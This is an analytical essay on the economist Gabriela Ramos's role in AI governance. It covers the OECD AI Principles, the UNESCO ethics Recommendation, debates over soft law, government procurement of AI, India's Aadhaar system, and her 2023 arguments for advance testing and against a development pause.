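# Gabriela Ramos on AI Regulation and Global AI Governance

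## Her posts at the OECD and UNESCO, and the 2019 AI Principles

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat who held senior posts at two international organisations when they produced early standards on artificial intelligence (AI). She was chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, when governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. At UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, she oversaw the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Both texts are soft law, which means that states adopt them but cannot be legally compelled to follow them. Much of what Ramos has said about AI since then concerns the gap between soft law and binding regulation, meaning rules in national law or a treaty whose breach carries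 a legal penalty, and what governments have to do at home to close that gap.

She started in the Mexican foreign service and later ran the OECD's office for Mexico and Latin America. In 2008 she became chief of staff to Angel Gurría, the OECD's secretary-general, and the organisation's sherpa, the official who negotiates for it in preparation for G7 and G20 summits. She moved to UNESCO in 2020 as assistant director-general for social and human sciences. Mexico nominated her for UNESCO director-general in March 2025, but she later withdrew. She is now a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Gabriela Ramos*.

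### How the OECD wrote the Principles

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018, its Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to convene a group of experts, which drew more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and once each at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. The committee turned the group's output into a draft and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

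The first half of the text is for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system. It sets out five principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, which includes reducing economic, social and gender inequalities.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and labour rights, and keep a capacity for human decision.
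3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and their makers should keep records of data and decisions and manage risk at every stage.
5. Accountability. AI actors answer for how their systems work, according to their roles.

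In the second half of the Principles, the OECD recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, shape an "enabling" policy environment, train people and prepare the labour market, and co-operate across borders.

The AI Principles are mostly loosely worded. They qualify companies' duties with phrases such as "appropriate to the context", and governments undertake only to review and adapt their rules "as appropriate", with the stated aim of encouraging innovation and competition. The Principles create no licence or regulator and require no testing before a product reaches the market. Ramos's later call for advance testing therefore goes well beyond what OECD members signed in 2019.

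On 9 June 2019 the G20 adopted its own AI Principles, drawn from the OECD's, and G20 leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit later that month. This brought in China, India and Russia, G20 members that had not signed the OECD text.

The OECD has revised the Principles twice. The 2019 definition of an AI system covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which fits a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot. In November 2023 the members added "content" to the list of outputs and accepted that a system's objectives may be implicit. According to the OECD's notes to the current text, a broader revision in May 2024 added disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, along with a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD now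 counts 47 adherents, up from 42.

### Her own part in 2019

Ramos held the post responsible for taking the OECD's work to the G20, and a later biography credits her with a contribution there. There is little else about her role in the public record. The OECD's account of the drafting attributes the work to the expert group and the committee, and does not mention the secretary-general's staff.

The World Economic Forum's *Gabriela Ramos*, a speaker's biography, says she "contributed to" several G20 results, including the adoption of the AI principles. This modest claim is plausible, because as sherpa she was in charge of OECD contributions to the G20, so the text's passage from the OECD to the G20 in June 2019 fell within her job. Other biographies leave it out. The OECD's *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, from 2020, lists as G20 and G7 achievements a target for women's employment, a forum on excess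 steel capacity, climate analysis and a business coalition for inclusive growth, "among many other deliverables". The Oxford profile lists the financial crisis, COVID-19, tax transparency and climate under her OECD years, and mentions AI only under her time at UNESCO. Short biographies omit things, but it is a little surprising that an AI governance institute would leave out the AI Principles if she had played a leading part in them.

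Gurría did most of the public speaking on AI. He gave a speech on the subject in Barcelona in February 2019, available as *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, and wrote the editorial *Setting course for a human-centred AI* (2019) for the OECD's magazine. He also addressed the G20 leaders in Osaka, where he welcomed their endorsement of an AI "centred on people" (OECD Observer, 2019).

Ramos gave few speeches and wrote few articles on AI from 2017 to 2020. On 11 March 2019, three days before the committee met to approve the draft Principles, she spoke at the OECD's Going Digital Summit, but on women in technology. According to Digital Watch's *Addressing digital divides (Parallel sessions)* (2019), she said that men did 85% of software development. Her Project Syndicate author page, *Gabriela Ramos*, lists no articles between one on gender data in January 2019 and one on AI in December 2022.

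The closest thing to a statement of her views is an article she wrote for the Canadian magazine Policy Options while at the OECD, no earlier than November 2018. It is about inequality in the digital economy and mentions AI mainly in a remark about who owns the patents. She argues that digital platforms can grow without hiring many people or spending much more, because serving an extra user costs them almost nothing. More users bring more data, and data brings money and talent that smaller rivals can't match. In her account, knowledge that once spread through the economy stays inside the leading companies. She cites an OECD figure that 250 firms, most of them in five countries, produce 70% of the world's research and development and patents.

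She proposed four remedies: better training throughout working life, social protection that follows workers from job to job, incentives to spread technology from leading firms to lagging ones, and a periodic review of regulation, to which she gave one sentence. So she already worried about concentrated corporate power before she worked on AI full-time, but her idea of what regulation should do about it was about as undeveloped as the one in the Principles.

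### The UNESCO Recommendation and the "mirror"

Her role at UNESCO is much easier to document. While the agency was still preparing its Recommendation, she told Research Professional News that there were "thousands of examples" of harm from AI built without ethical thought, including severe gender bias. In *From code to cooperation* (2025), an op-ed for a South African newspaper, she wrote that she was proud to have led the Recommendation's development and deployment, and credited the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem with leading the drafting.

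The Recommendation is based on four values: human rights and dignity, peaceful and just societies, diversity and inclusion, and a flourishing environment. It covers more subjects than the OECD text, with passages on surveillance, data protection and the environment, and has far more signatories. The number rose from 193 to 194 in 2023, when the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, rejoined UNESCO. The United States was not a member when the others adopted the text.

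In February 2024, at a forum in Slovenia, UNESCO launched a public website called the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory. That day, Ramos explained to Caty Arévalo of the Spanish news agency EFE how a text without penalties could change anything. UNESCO and a government first use a questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, to examine the country's laws, institutions and skills for governing AI. The government then draws up a plan. UNESCO publishes the diagnosis and the plan on the observatory, which Ramos called a kind of "mirror" of what states are really doing, "beyond grand declarations". Anyone can then see which governments are paying attention, and those that aren't risk their reputation with other governments, journalists and citizens.

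Ramos also looked to national governments to act. They can't check on every developer, she said, but they can regulate to remove bias from algorithms, train their officials to supervise AI, and refuse to buy systems that discriminate. She put government purchasing at about 12% of a country's GDP. States already have all of these powers, and one of them, regulation, is ordinary binding law. On her account, then, the international text is a way to get states to use them.

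An obvious weakness of the observatory is that it covers governments, and a country with an excellent assessment may have no say over the companies whose products its citizens use. In the same interview, Ramos estimated that more than 80% of AI technology comes from the United States and China.

### The dispute over soft law

The OECD text shows that soft law can be adopted and updated quickly. It took a year from the decision to convene experts to adoption, while the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, took more than three from proposal to entry into force. When generative AI made the old definition look dated, the responsible committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023 and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a research programme at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, adds another advantage: more states are willing to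 join a non-binding agreement because breaking it carries no penalty. K4DD calls UNESCO the most influential body in the field, largely because of the number of signatures it has gathered. That seems too generous, because when states risk so little by joining, the number of members doesn't tell us much about how they behave afterwards.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi objects to that same feature in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026). He argues that each declaration without enforcement lowers the weight of all the others, much as printing money lowers the value of every note. In his account, governments and companies learn that signing has no consequences. They keep signing because it requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad, but they change little. Floridi has supported soft law in the past and still accepts it where it is "iterative", meaning that it leads step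 by step to a binding instrument. He objects to "substitutive" soft law, which takes the place of one. He offers four signs that a text is iterative: a review or expiry clause, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and some obligation to monitor or report.

He scores the UNESCO Recommendation as having none of the four. He treats the OECD Principles as a partial exception, because OECD members review one another's policies and EU legislators referred to the Principles while making the AI Act. This is awkward for Ramos, because she led the UNESCO text, which does worse, and her own part in the OECD Principles is hard to trace.

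The scoring is open to challenge, though. Floridi finds no monitoring mechanism in the UNESCO text, whereas Ramos told EFE that the framework has mechanisms for follow-up and accountability. Her Oxford profile cites readiness assessments in more than 80 countries. Those assessments and a public observatory are monitoring in any ordinary sense of the word, but they are voluntary, and a government that ignores them risks some embarrassment at most. The OECD text has a reporting duty and a five-year review, but it has no timetable for a binding successor and spreads its duties across all AI actors "according to their respective roles". It therefore shows perhaps two of the four signs. The gap between the two texts is narrower than Floridi makes it.

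He also argues that unenforced principles do harm by persuading the public that somebody is in charge. His examples include Robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. He notes that both countries had adopted AI ethics principles. But both systems were running before the OECD Principles existed, so they are poor evidence of what principles can or can't prevent. They are better evidence for binding law, since a court in The Hague struck down SyRI in 2020 for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty.

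Carme Artigas, a former Spanish digitalisation minister who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, reached a similar conclusion about that body's recommendations. "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense," she said in Dubai in February 2024, as TIME reported. On the same occasion, Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government, argued for broad participation because many countries of the Global South have no seat in the G7 or the EU but can take part in the UN. A strict treaty among a few rich states would do little for those countries.

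The OECD Principles have had one clear effect on law, through their definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN use this definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which determines which products the Act covers, follows the revised OECD wording almost word for word. This does not show that the Act's duties and fines came from the Principles.

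The larger numbers are weaker evidence of the Principles' influence. By May 2023, over 1,000 policy initiatives had been reported in more than 70 jurisdictions. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* describes them as following the Principles. But governments report these initiatives themselves, and the OECD's review of them counts national strategies and ethics frameworks alongside AI-specific regulation. Some of the initiatives would surely have happened without the Principles.

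CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* notes that the OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines underlie many national laws, a precedent that defenders of soft law can cite. Floridi accepts that European data protection law grew out of decades of soft law, but thinks the conditions that made this possible, such as a dominant regulator and a well-defined subject, are mostly missing for AI.

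The evidence on the UNESCO Recommendation is thinner, and much of it comes from Ramos. In her 2025 op-ed she called it "more than a regulation" and wrote that it was already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. A strategy can lead to legislation, a procurement rule or a new supervisory office, but it may also never be put into practice. She named South Africa as one of the first countries to implement the Recommendation, but she did not name any statute that had resulted from it.

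## The 2022 article with Mariana Mazzucato: what governments must be able to do

On 26 December 2022, less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ramos published *AI in the Common Interest* with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who argues that states should shape markets as well as correct them. The article argued that governments ought to be in charge of AI but that most of them lacked the means. It introduced state capacity, the theme that runs through Ramos's later writing. State capacity here means a government's own staff, skills, money and institutions for building, buying and supervising AI.

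### The argument

Ramos and Mazzucato begin with who owns AI. They write that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment worldwide between 2013 and 2021, and that a few companies control both the technology and the data behind it. They argue that the public should share in the rewards because governments also invest large sums in AI.

Ramos and Mazzucato argue that when the state leaves companies to regulate themselves, it ends up paying for the damage afterwards, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. With AI, they doubt that stepping in afterwards would work, because developers are often surprised by what their own systems can do.

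Governments are badly placed to act any earlier because they have outsourced so much work. The article explains only briefly how this does harm, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A ministry that hands its computer systems to contractors stops employing people who understand them. It then can't judge what the next contractor is offering, and the companies end up writing the terms. Losing this expertise matters most in practice, because a government without it could not use new powers or a larger budget well.

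The evidence on ownership is weaker than it looks. The 80% figure shows that investment is concentrated in two countries, but it doesn't measure concentration among companies. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 100 firms, mainly American and Chinese, account for roughly 40% of corporate research spending on AI. That spending is concentrated, but in far more than a handful of firms. The gap between countries is much clearer. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produce 87% of notable AI models, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

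Ramos softened the point a little in her 2025 op-ed, writing that open-source models and falling costs had widened access, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved that foundational AI was no longer exclusive to Big Tech. A year later she again described a handful of American companies as dominating the frontier. Both accounts can be true if a few firms build the most capable models and cheaper ones spread widely soon afterwards.

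### Missions and conditions

The remedy in the 2022 article is "mission-oriented" policy, in which a government chooses a public goal, then funds and coordinates whoever will help reach it. For instance, a health ministry might set out to halve the time it takes to diagnose tuberculosis and invest alongside firms, hospitals and universities that accept that aim. Ramos and Mazzucato call this "picking the willing", a play on the complaint that governments try to pick winners.

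Companies that take public money would also have to accept conditions. Mazzucato listed these in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate: clear goals that businesses must answer for, high labour, social and environmental standards, a share of the profits for the public, and more openness from Big Tech. Her main examples of what public direction can achieve are the internet, whose open design owes much to a US defence research agency, and GPS, which the US military built and later opened to civilians. These examples show that states have paid for much of the digital economy's foundations, but the case for profit-sharing depends on how large the public share in today's AI models is, which they don't establish.

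It is hard to say how much of this is Ramos's own view, because she wrote the article with Mazzucato, who has long written about missions and funding conditions. When Ramos wrote about the subject alone in 2023, she kept the argument about capacity and reused several passages almost word for word, on self-regulation and on the need to work with the private sector, but she left out missions and funding conditions. In later texts, she attached her conditions to government purchases instead.

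### The shortage of expertise

Ramos (2023) accepted that governments don't know enough about AI, but she didn't see this as a reason to leave it unregulated. In *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, an article for an Indian development journal that carries the note "Views are personal", she wrote that governments lacking experts should spend much more on attracting and retraining them. She also wanted a high-level office to coordinate the ministries, an AI policy that outlasts any one government, and perhaps an independent licensing agency.

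Her logic is sound, since a shortage of food inspectors would not justify having no food safety law. But training staff to regulate AI takes years, and AI companies can pay the same people several times a civil service salary. Ramos did not say how governments should compete for staff or what they should do in the meantime.

Ramos's own figures suggest that the problem is still large. In *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, slides from 2025, when she was a candidate for UNESCO director-general, she reported that fewer than 25% of the countries that had gone through UNESCO's readiness assessment had enough regulatory capacity to supervise complex AI systems. More than 60% had no formal way to monitor AI's effects on society. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* cites a regional index that sums up Latin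 America's record as a lot of planning and little action.

In her 2024 interview with Arévalo, Ramos advised training officials and setting rules for what governments buy. This advice is a partial answer, though she didn't present it as one. A ministry that follows it has a smaller task, because it has to understand only the systems it is about to use.

Ramos narrowed this further in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* (2026). Most countries can't build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and she thinks they shouldn't try. She wants them to invest in smaller open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and adapt them to local languages, needs and values. She says this requires four "I's": investments, institutions, infrastructure and incentives.

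The World Bank similarly advises poorer countries to use existing AI, adapt it, and build their own capabilities only where necessary, the Rwandan news site KT Press reported in August 2026. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* offers a rival approach. It recommends helping charities fine-tune existing frontier models (train them further on a modest set of examples) for languages such as Swahili. For languages with little written material, it recommends collecting data first.

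A government choosing between a frontier model and a small open one is largely choosing between quality and control. The frontier model will usually perform better, but the company that hosts it can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. A government can run a small open model on its own machines, which comes close to what Ramos and Mazzucato wanted in 2022, when they wrote that states should not have to rely on companies for sensitive systems. The government would still depend on someone else to release the next version. Control probably matters more for welfare records, while quality matters more for a chatbot that advises farmers.

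Most governments are doing neither. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit, interviewed more than 50 procurement experts and found that off-the-shelf products dominate, such as the chatbots that Google and Microsoft bundle with their office software, according to StateScoop.

### How a purchase would work

Ramos's most concrete proposal concerns public procurement, meaning what governments buy from companies and the conditions they attach. She put this spending at 12% of GDP in 2024 and at roughly 13%, for OECD countries, in 2026, which matches the figure in the OECD's *AI in public procurement*. Poorer countries spend about the same share, some $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, but AI makes up only a small part of that. The percentage therefore makes her argument look stronger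 than it is, because it includes roads, medicines and school meals, while an AI company cares mainly about the budget for AI.

In her 2026 article, Ramos listed the terms she wants in contracts. The supplier would keep data in the country and disclose how its algorithms work, and people would have an effective way to challenge harmful decisions. High-risk systems would go through safety tests before anyone used them. Governments would reward companies that meet ethical standards and exclude those that don't.

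Suppose a social affairs ministry wants software to pick out benefit claims for closer checking. Before buying any, it should examine its own data, computers and staff, as the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) recommends. If officials have spent years checking claims from poor districts more often than others, software that learns from their records will probably do the same. The ministry must then find out whether a suitable product exists. If it doesn't, the Center for Global Development suggests hiring a firm to build one or, where there are no suppliers, attracting them with prizes and similar rewards.

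Next, the ministry publishes a tender that includes Ramos's terms and rules out bidders who refuse them. It tests the leading product on old claims with known outcomes, comparing error rates between women and men and across regions. It then runs a small live trial. If the ministry buys the system, it tells claimants that software is involved, gives a named official the power to overturn the result, and keeps the right to take its data to another supplier.

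Almost every step needs somebody in the ministry who can design a test and understand the result. Procurement uses state capacity, so a government that has none can't make up for the lack by buying.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

Ramos generally assumes that the state will be the party insisting on safeguards. A draft from March 2026 shows that this assumption can fail. In it, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. Much of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) resembles her list. Suppliers would have had to keep government data in agreed places, return it in open formats and let the government run its own tests at any time. They could not have used the data to train their models.

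But the same draft gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and it overrode any conflicting commercial terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the American law firm Baker Botts, concluded that these provisions override vendors' safety policies. At about the same time, the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits of this kind.

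After industry objected, GSA published a new draft in June that restricts the licence to the purposes set out in each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. It is awkward for Ramos that mainly suppliers got the licence narrowed, because she wants democracies to stop relying on private companies to defend their values.

Olivier Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, objects to "governance by procurement" more broadly. Alais argues that governments and companies negotiate these contracts without transparency, and that the people affected have no remedy and mostly live in countries that have no part in the negotiations. Ramos partly answers this objection when she writes that procurement is not enough and that "legislation must follow", including bans on mass surveillance and on political manipulation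 with AI. National law can bind the government as a buyer, which a contract that the government drafts for itself can't do. But this suggests that the bans should come first, because a licence for any lawful purpose allows whatever the law hasn't yet banned.

Small states have a different problem, because they can't dictate terms at all. This can happen to buyers even in the United States. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells software to a federal agency and has to vouch for its AI provider, even though it uses the provider's model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. A ministry in a small country is in much the same position. The Center for Global Development adds that poorer countries often have few suppliers to choose from and limited administrative capacity.

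Ramos replies that access to their markets gives countries real influence. This is true of the European Union or India, but much less true of Paraguay or Malawi. A small state's best protection is probably the ability to leave a supplier, which requires portable data, an open model as a fallback and, where possible, a local supplier that needs the government's business. Small states could also buy together, an option she doesn't discuss in the article.

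### India's Aadhaar

Ramos cites India as an example of a state that built technology for itself. In 2026 she called its experience a "useful model" and praised Aadhaar, which identifies people by fingerprints, iris scans and a number, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money between bank accounts instantly and for free. She wrote that India had shown how to deploy technology at scale to meet people's everyday needs.

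Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion living holders in March 2026, and more than 3,100 benefit schemes use it, according to Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*. At the AI summit in India in February, Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's former chief architect, said that a decade of digital investment had brought a billion people into the formal system (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma*, 2026). Joining that system is a real gain for someone who had no papers and no bank account.

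Whether it meets everyday needs is more doubtful. *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) describes how poor families in rural Rajasthan collect subsidised grain. Every month a family member puts a finger on a scanner at the ration shop, and the shopkeeper can release the grain only if the print matches. After three failures the shop can send a code to the person's registered phone, but a family that can manage neither gets no grain. Farm work wears fingerprints down, so many families send their children, who miss school to go. When the connection fails, people wait or come back another day, and labourers lose wages.

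Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at Ashoka University, cites a study of the food programme in the state of Jharkhand. It found that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the rollout. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Banerjee (2026) also notes that the best evidence for biometric welfare payments comes from a trial of a smartcard system separate from Aadhaar. That large randomised trial, in Andhra Pradesh, found less delay and less theft.

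The privacy objection is that banks, phone companies, the tax office and welfare agencies all hold the same number, so any two of them can match their records. In 2017, agents for the phone company Airtel used fingerprint checks for SIM cards to open bank accounts that customers had not asked for. About 1.9 billion rupees in cooking-gas subsidies went into more than three million of these accounts. Banerjee would instead give each organisation its own revocable code, which would keep a digital identity system but make it much harder to match records.

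Aadhaar's defenders can cite a 2018 ruling in which India's Supreme Court upheld the system by four votes to one, though it limited compulsory use outside welfare. The authority that runs Aadhaar has denied data breaches and said that enrolment is not compulsory, but The Express Tribune reported a study that found it compulsory in practice for bank accounts, SIM cards and school enrolment. In a survey of 167,000 people, 92% said they were satisfied. Panigrahi (2020) objects in *#MarginalizedAadhaar* that the survey report ignored surveillance and that people from marginalised groups described a different experience in interviews. The survey and the interviews are compatible, because a 1% failure rate in a system this large would affect 13 million people.

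Aadhaar does poorly by Ramos's standards. In 2022 she and Mazzucato warned that algorithms for managing welfare might discriminate against families in real need, and in 2026 she wanted people to have an effective way to challenge harmful automated decisions. A labourer whose fingerprint won't scan can use a phone code instead, but only if a phone is available. Mazzucato has since become more critical of this kind of project. In a 2026 work quoted by Mudliar, she and two colleagues complain that the usual economic case for digital public infrastructure neglects the quality of outcomes. UPI, which Mudliar calls highly successful and which nobody has to use to collect their grain, would have been a better example for Ramos.

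## Generative AI in 2023: her case for advance testing and against a pause

Three months after *AI in the Common Interest* appeared, the debate shifted from how governments should steer AI to whether companies should pause its development. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed it. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

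The signatories also wanted labs and researchers to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted governments to "dramatically accelerate" their work on AI rules. They also called for liability rules, watermarks for AI-generated content, and new authorities to track advanced AI and the large data centres used to train it.

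### UNESCO's reply

UNESCO answered on 30 March by calling on all countries to carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI immediately. *UNESCO calls on all Governments to implement Global Ethical Framework ‘without delay’* (Allinson, 2023) reproduces almost all of the agency's press release, which describes the Recommendation as providing "all the necessary safeguards". The release quotes only Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, who said that "the world needs stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence" and that "we have to walk the talk".

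The line that industry self-regulation is "clearly not sufficient" is UNESCO's own text, with no named speaker, and Fox News also attributed it to the agency. The release does not mention Ramos, although she was the official in charge of the Recommendation. Later that year, she repeated the sentence almost word for word in an article.

UNESCO also noted in the release that states are supposed to report on their progress every four years. This light monitoring duty counts against Floridi's finding that the Recommendation has none.

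Ramos gave an interview within a month of the letter. CILAC Forum's *All Posts By Manu González Pascual*, a page on the Latin American science forum's website, carries the headline "The question is not whether artificial intelligence has to be regulated, but how". Ramos compared technology with medicines, which must pass quality checks before anyone can sell them.

### Why self-regulation had to end

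She developed the comparison in the 2023 article *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, where she also answered the complaint that governments lack expertise. "The era of light-touch ex-post self-regulation is ending for good," Ramos wrote. She argued that governments should use ex ante regulation, with rules that apply before a product reaches the market, instead of stepping in after something has gone wrong.

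Part of her case is about scale. Older AI systems caused harm in limited settings, as when a company used a skewed sample of data to choose a chief executive or design a medical device. A language model brings the same biases to everything people use it for, including schoolwork, research and office jobs. Ramos also wrote that adoption and capability were growing in weeks rather than years, which leaves little time to collect evidence of harm and then legislate.

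She also pointed out that developers call their products "experimental" and often discover problems only after release. She repeated her point from 2022 that developers are often surprised by their own systems, which leaves little reason to trust their assurances about what those systems can do.

This is a good argument for testing, but it also shows its limits. A system that surprises its developers will surprise outside testers too, and some faults will appear only when millions of people use it. Regulators would therefore need to keep checking after release. UNESCO's tool for such checks, the ethical impact assessment, is meant for use both before and after release.

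### Bias, jobs and energy

UNESCO had just analyzed ChatGPT and similar models, and Ramos took her three main problems from that analysis. The first is fairness and verifiability. Companies disclose little about their training data, and some refuse to disclose anything. She thought a chatbot should at least give real references for its factual claims, so users can check them and the original authors get credit.

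That October, she gave examples of AI bias in a video for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting held that year in Kyoto. According to IGF's *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023), a rough transcript of the session, she said that ChatGPT's stories showed stereotyped characters as less powerful and defined them by their looks and family roles. She also cited a researcher who could not get the image generator Midjourney to show a Black doctor treating white children. Whatever the prompt, it produced a white doctor treating Black children.

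On jobs, she argued that foundation models differ from robots and earlier software, which mostly took over low- and middle-skilled tasks. The new models can write, analyse data and make graphs. She thought that supporting people while they change jobs, which can be "long and painful", is harder than predicting the jobs of the future, the focus of much of the debate. She wanted retraining, and a safety net for those who can't retrain. She also mentioned the "ghost workers", often in poor countries and in bad conditions, who rate answers to help train the models.

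Her environmental example is BLOOM, a language model whose training used as much energy as an average American household does in 41 years. Its emissions were about 25 times those of one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. A full small airliner would emit more on that trip, and millions of people can use a model after one training run. The other three models in her source used more energy than BLOOM, but the concern still has to be about how many models companies train and how heavily people use them. She gave no figures for either.

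Advance testing works well for only one of these problems, biased or false output. A tester can ask a chatbot for a thousand stories and count the stereotypes, or check whether its references exist. But testing a model can't show how many translators will lose their work. The energy for training has also already been used by the time a model is ready for a release test, so a rule on energy would have to apply before training starts.

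### Testing, liability and a licence

The IGF video describes the impact assessment as a way for developers, buyers and affected groups to predict a system's consequences and reduce the risks before release. In February 2024, Ramos told Arévalo that she wanted the checking done by somebody unconnected with the development team, "fresh eyes" who could question even the assumptions behind an algorithm. They would ask whether the data respect privacy and represent the population.

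In the same interview she called for "a kind of black box" that would show, when something goes wrong, which data and algorithms went into a system. She evidently meant something like an aircraft's flight recorder, since in AI the term usually means a system whose workings nobody can see. The record would help explain why a hiring program rejects women, because investigators could look for an imbalance in its data. It would help less when a chatbot gives one user dangerous advice. The equivalent of a flight recorder there would be a log of the conversation and the model version in use, which she didn't mention.

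The 2023 article also calls for liability rules, without saying who should pay. If a bank builds a loan adviser on another company's foundation model and the adviser discriminates, the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that adapted it or the bank. A liability law has to divide the blame among them. Her black box would be useful for that, because the bank can't defend itself without records that only the model's developer holds.

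Her most ambitious idea is an independent agency that assesses and licenses AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. She wrote only that governments should seriously consider it, and that a stronger data protection authority might take on the role instead. The FDA mostly reviews evidence from manufacturers' own trials, and a manufacturer can't sell a drug until the agency has found it safe and effective for a stated use.

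A foundation model has no stated use. The same model may write poems, summarise medical notes and screen job applicants, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Ramos did not choose between two ways an agency could license such models. It could license each sensitive use separately, which is close to how regulators approve medicines but would leave the underlying model unlicensed. Or it could license the model itself, but then it would have to decide what level of safety is enough for uses nobody has thought of yet.

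Microsoft had proposed something similar in a white paper that she counted among the "steps in the right direction". The paper proposed applying existing law to AI applications and adding a licensing regime for foundation models, like the one for telephone networks. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and led the business council that helps UNESCO put the Recommendation into practice. Microsoft's support doesn't make licensing a bad idea, but a licence costs a small developer proportionally far more than Microsoft. Ramos, who has worried about concentrated corporate power since she worked at the OECD, does not explain how smaller firms would get one.

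She also argued that regulation is good for business, citing evidence from the consultancy McKinsey that companies which improve their environmental and social scores tend to earn higher shareholder returns afterwards. This is weak evidence about licensing, because those companies chose to improve, and well-run firms may be better both at raising their scores and at earning returns.

### "We do not need a pause"

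Ramos rejected the pause in a few sentences, under a heading that groups "AI pauses" with "regulation myths". She seems to reason that companies won't prevent the harm on their own, and that the UNESCO Recommendation already provides the necessary guarantees but governments lack the capacity to apply it. On this view, governments should "redouble efforts" to shape the technology, and a pause is unnecessary.

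The claim that the guarantees already existed is hard to accept, because the Recommendation is soft law and could not have stopped any company from releasing anything. If it had been enough, she would not have needed to ask for liability rules and a licensing agency in the same article. She could reply that the Recommendation tells states to build such institutions, but then the guarantees begin only once states have built them, and the pause was meant to cover some of the time until then.

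Building state capacity doesn't exclude a pause either. Governments could have hired experts and drafted laws while labs suspended one kind of work, and the signatories' requests to governments look much like her own. The pause was also narrower than her reply implies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, and left other research and existing products alone. ChatGPT would therefore have stayed available to people on low incomes, for whom Ramos thought it could be an excellent way to learn.

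There are better reasons to agree with her. The harms she cared about came mostly from models already in use, so a pause in training would not have removed the stereotypes from ChatGPT. Six months was also very little time to prepare governments to supervise AI. By her own figures, most of the countries UNESCO had assessed still could not supervise complex AI two years later. To enforce a moratorium, governments would also have to be able to find out what is running in data centres. This last point applies only to the few countries with large AI labs, and most of the states UNESCO was advising had none.

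It is difficult to tell how quickly governments were moving in 2023. UNESCO said in March that it was working with more than 40 countries on AI rules. Ramos's article, published months later, says "more than 30", and in October she spoke of 50. In the IGF video, she described a project with the Dutch digital infrastructure authority to prepare European regulators to supervise AI under the coming AI Act. The project is a good example of what she meant by capacity, although the Netherlands already had plenty of it.

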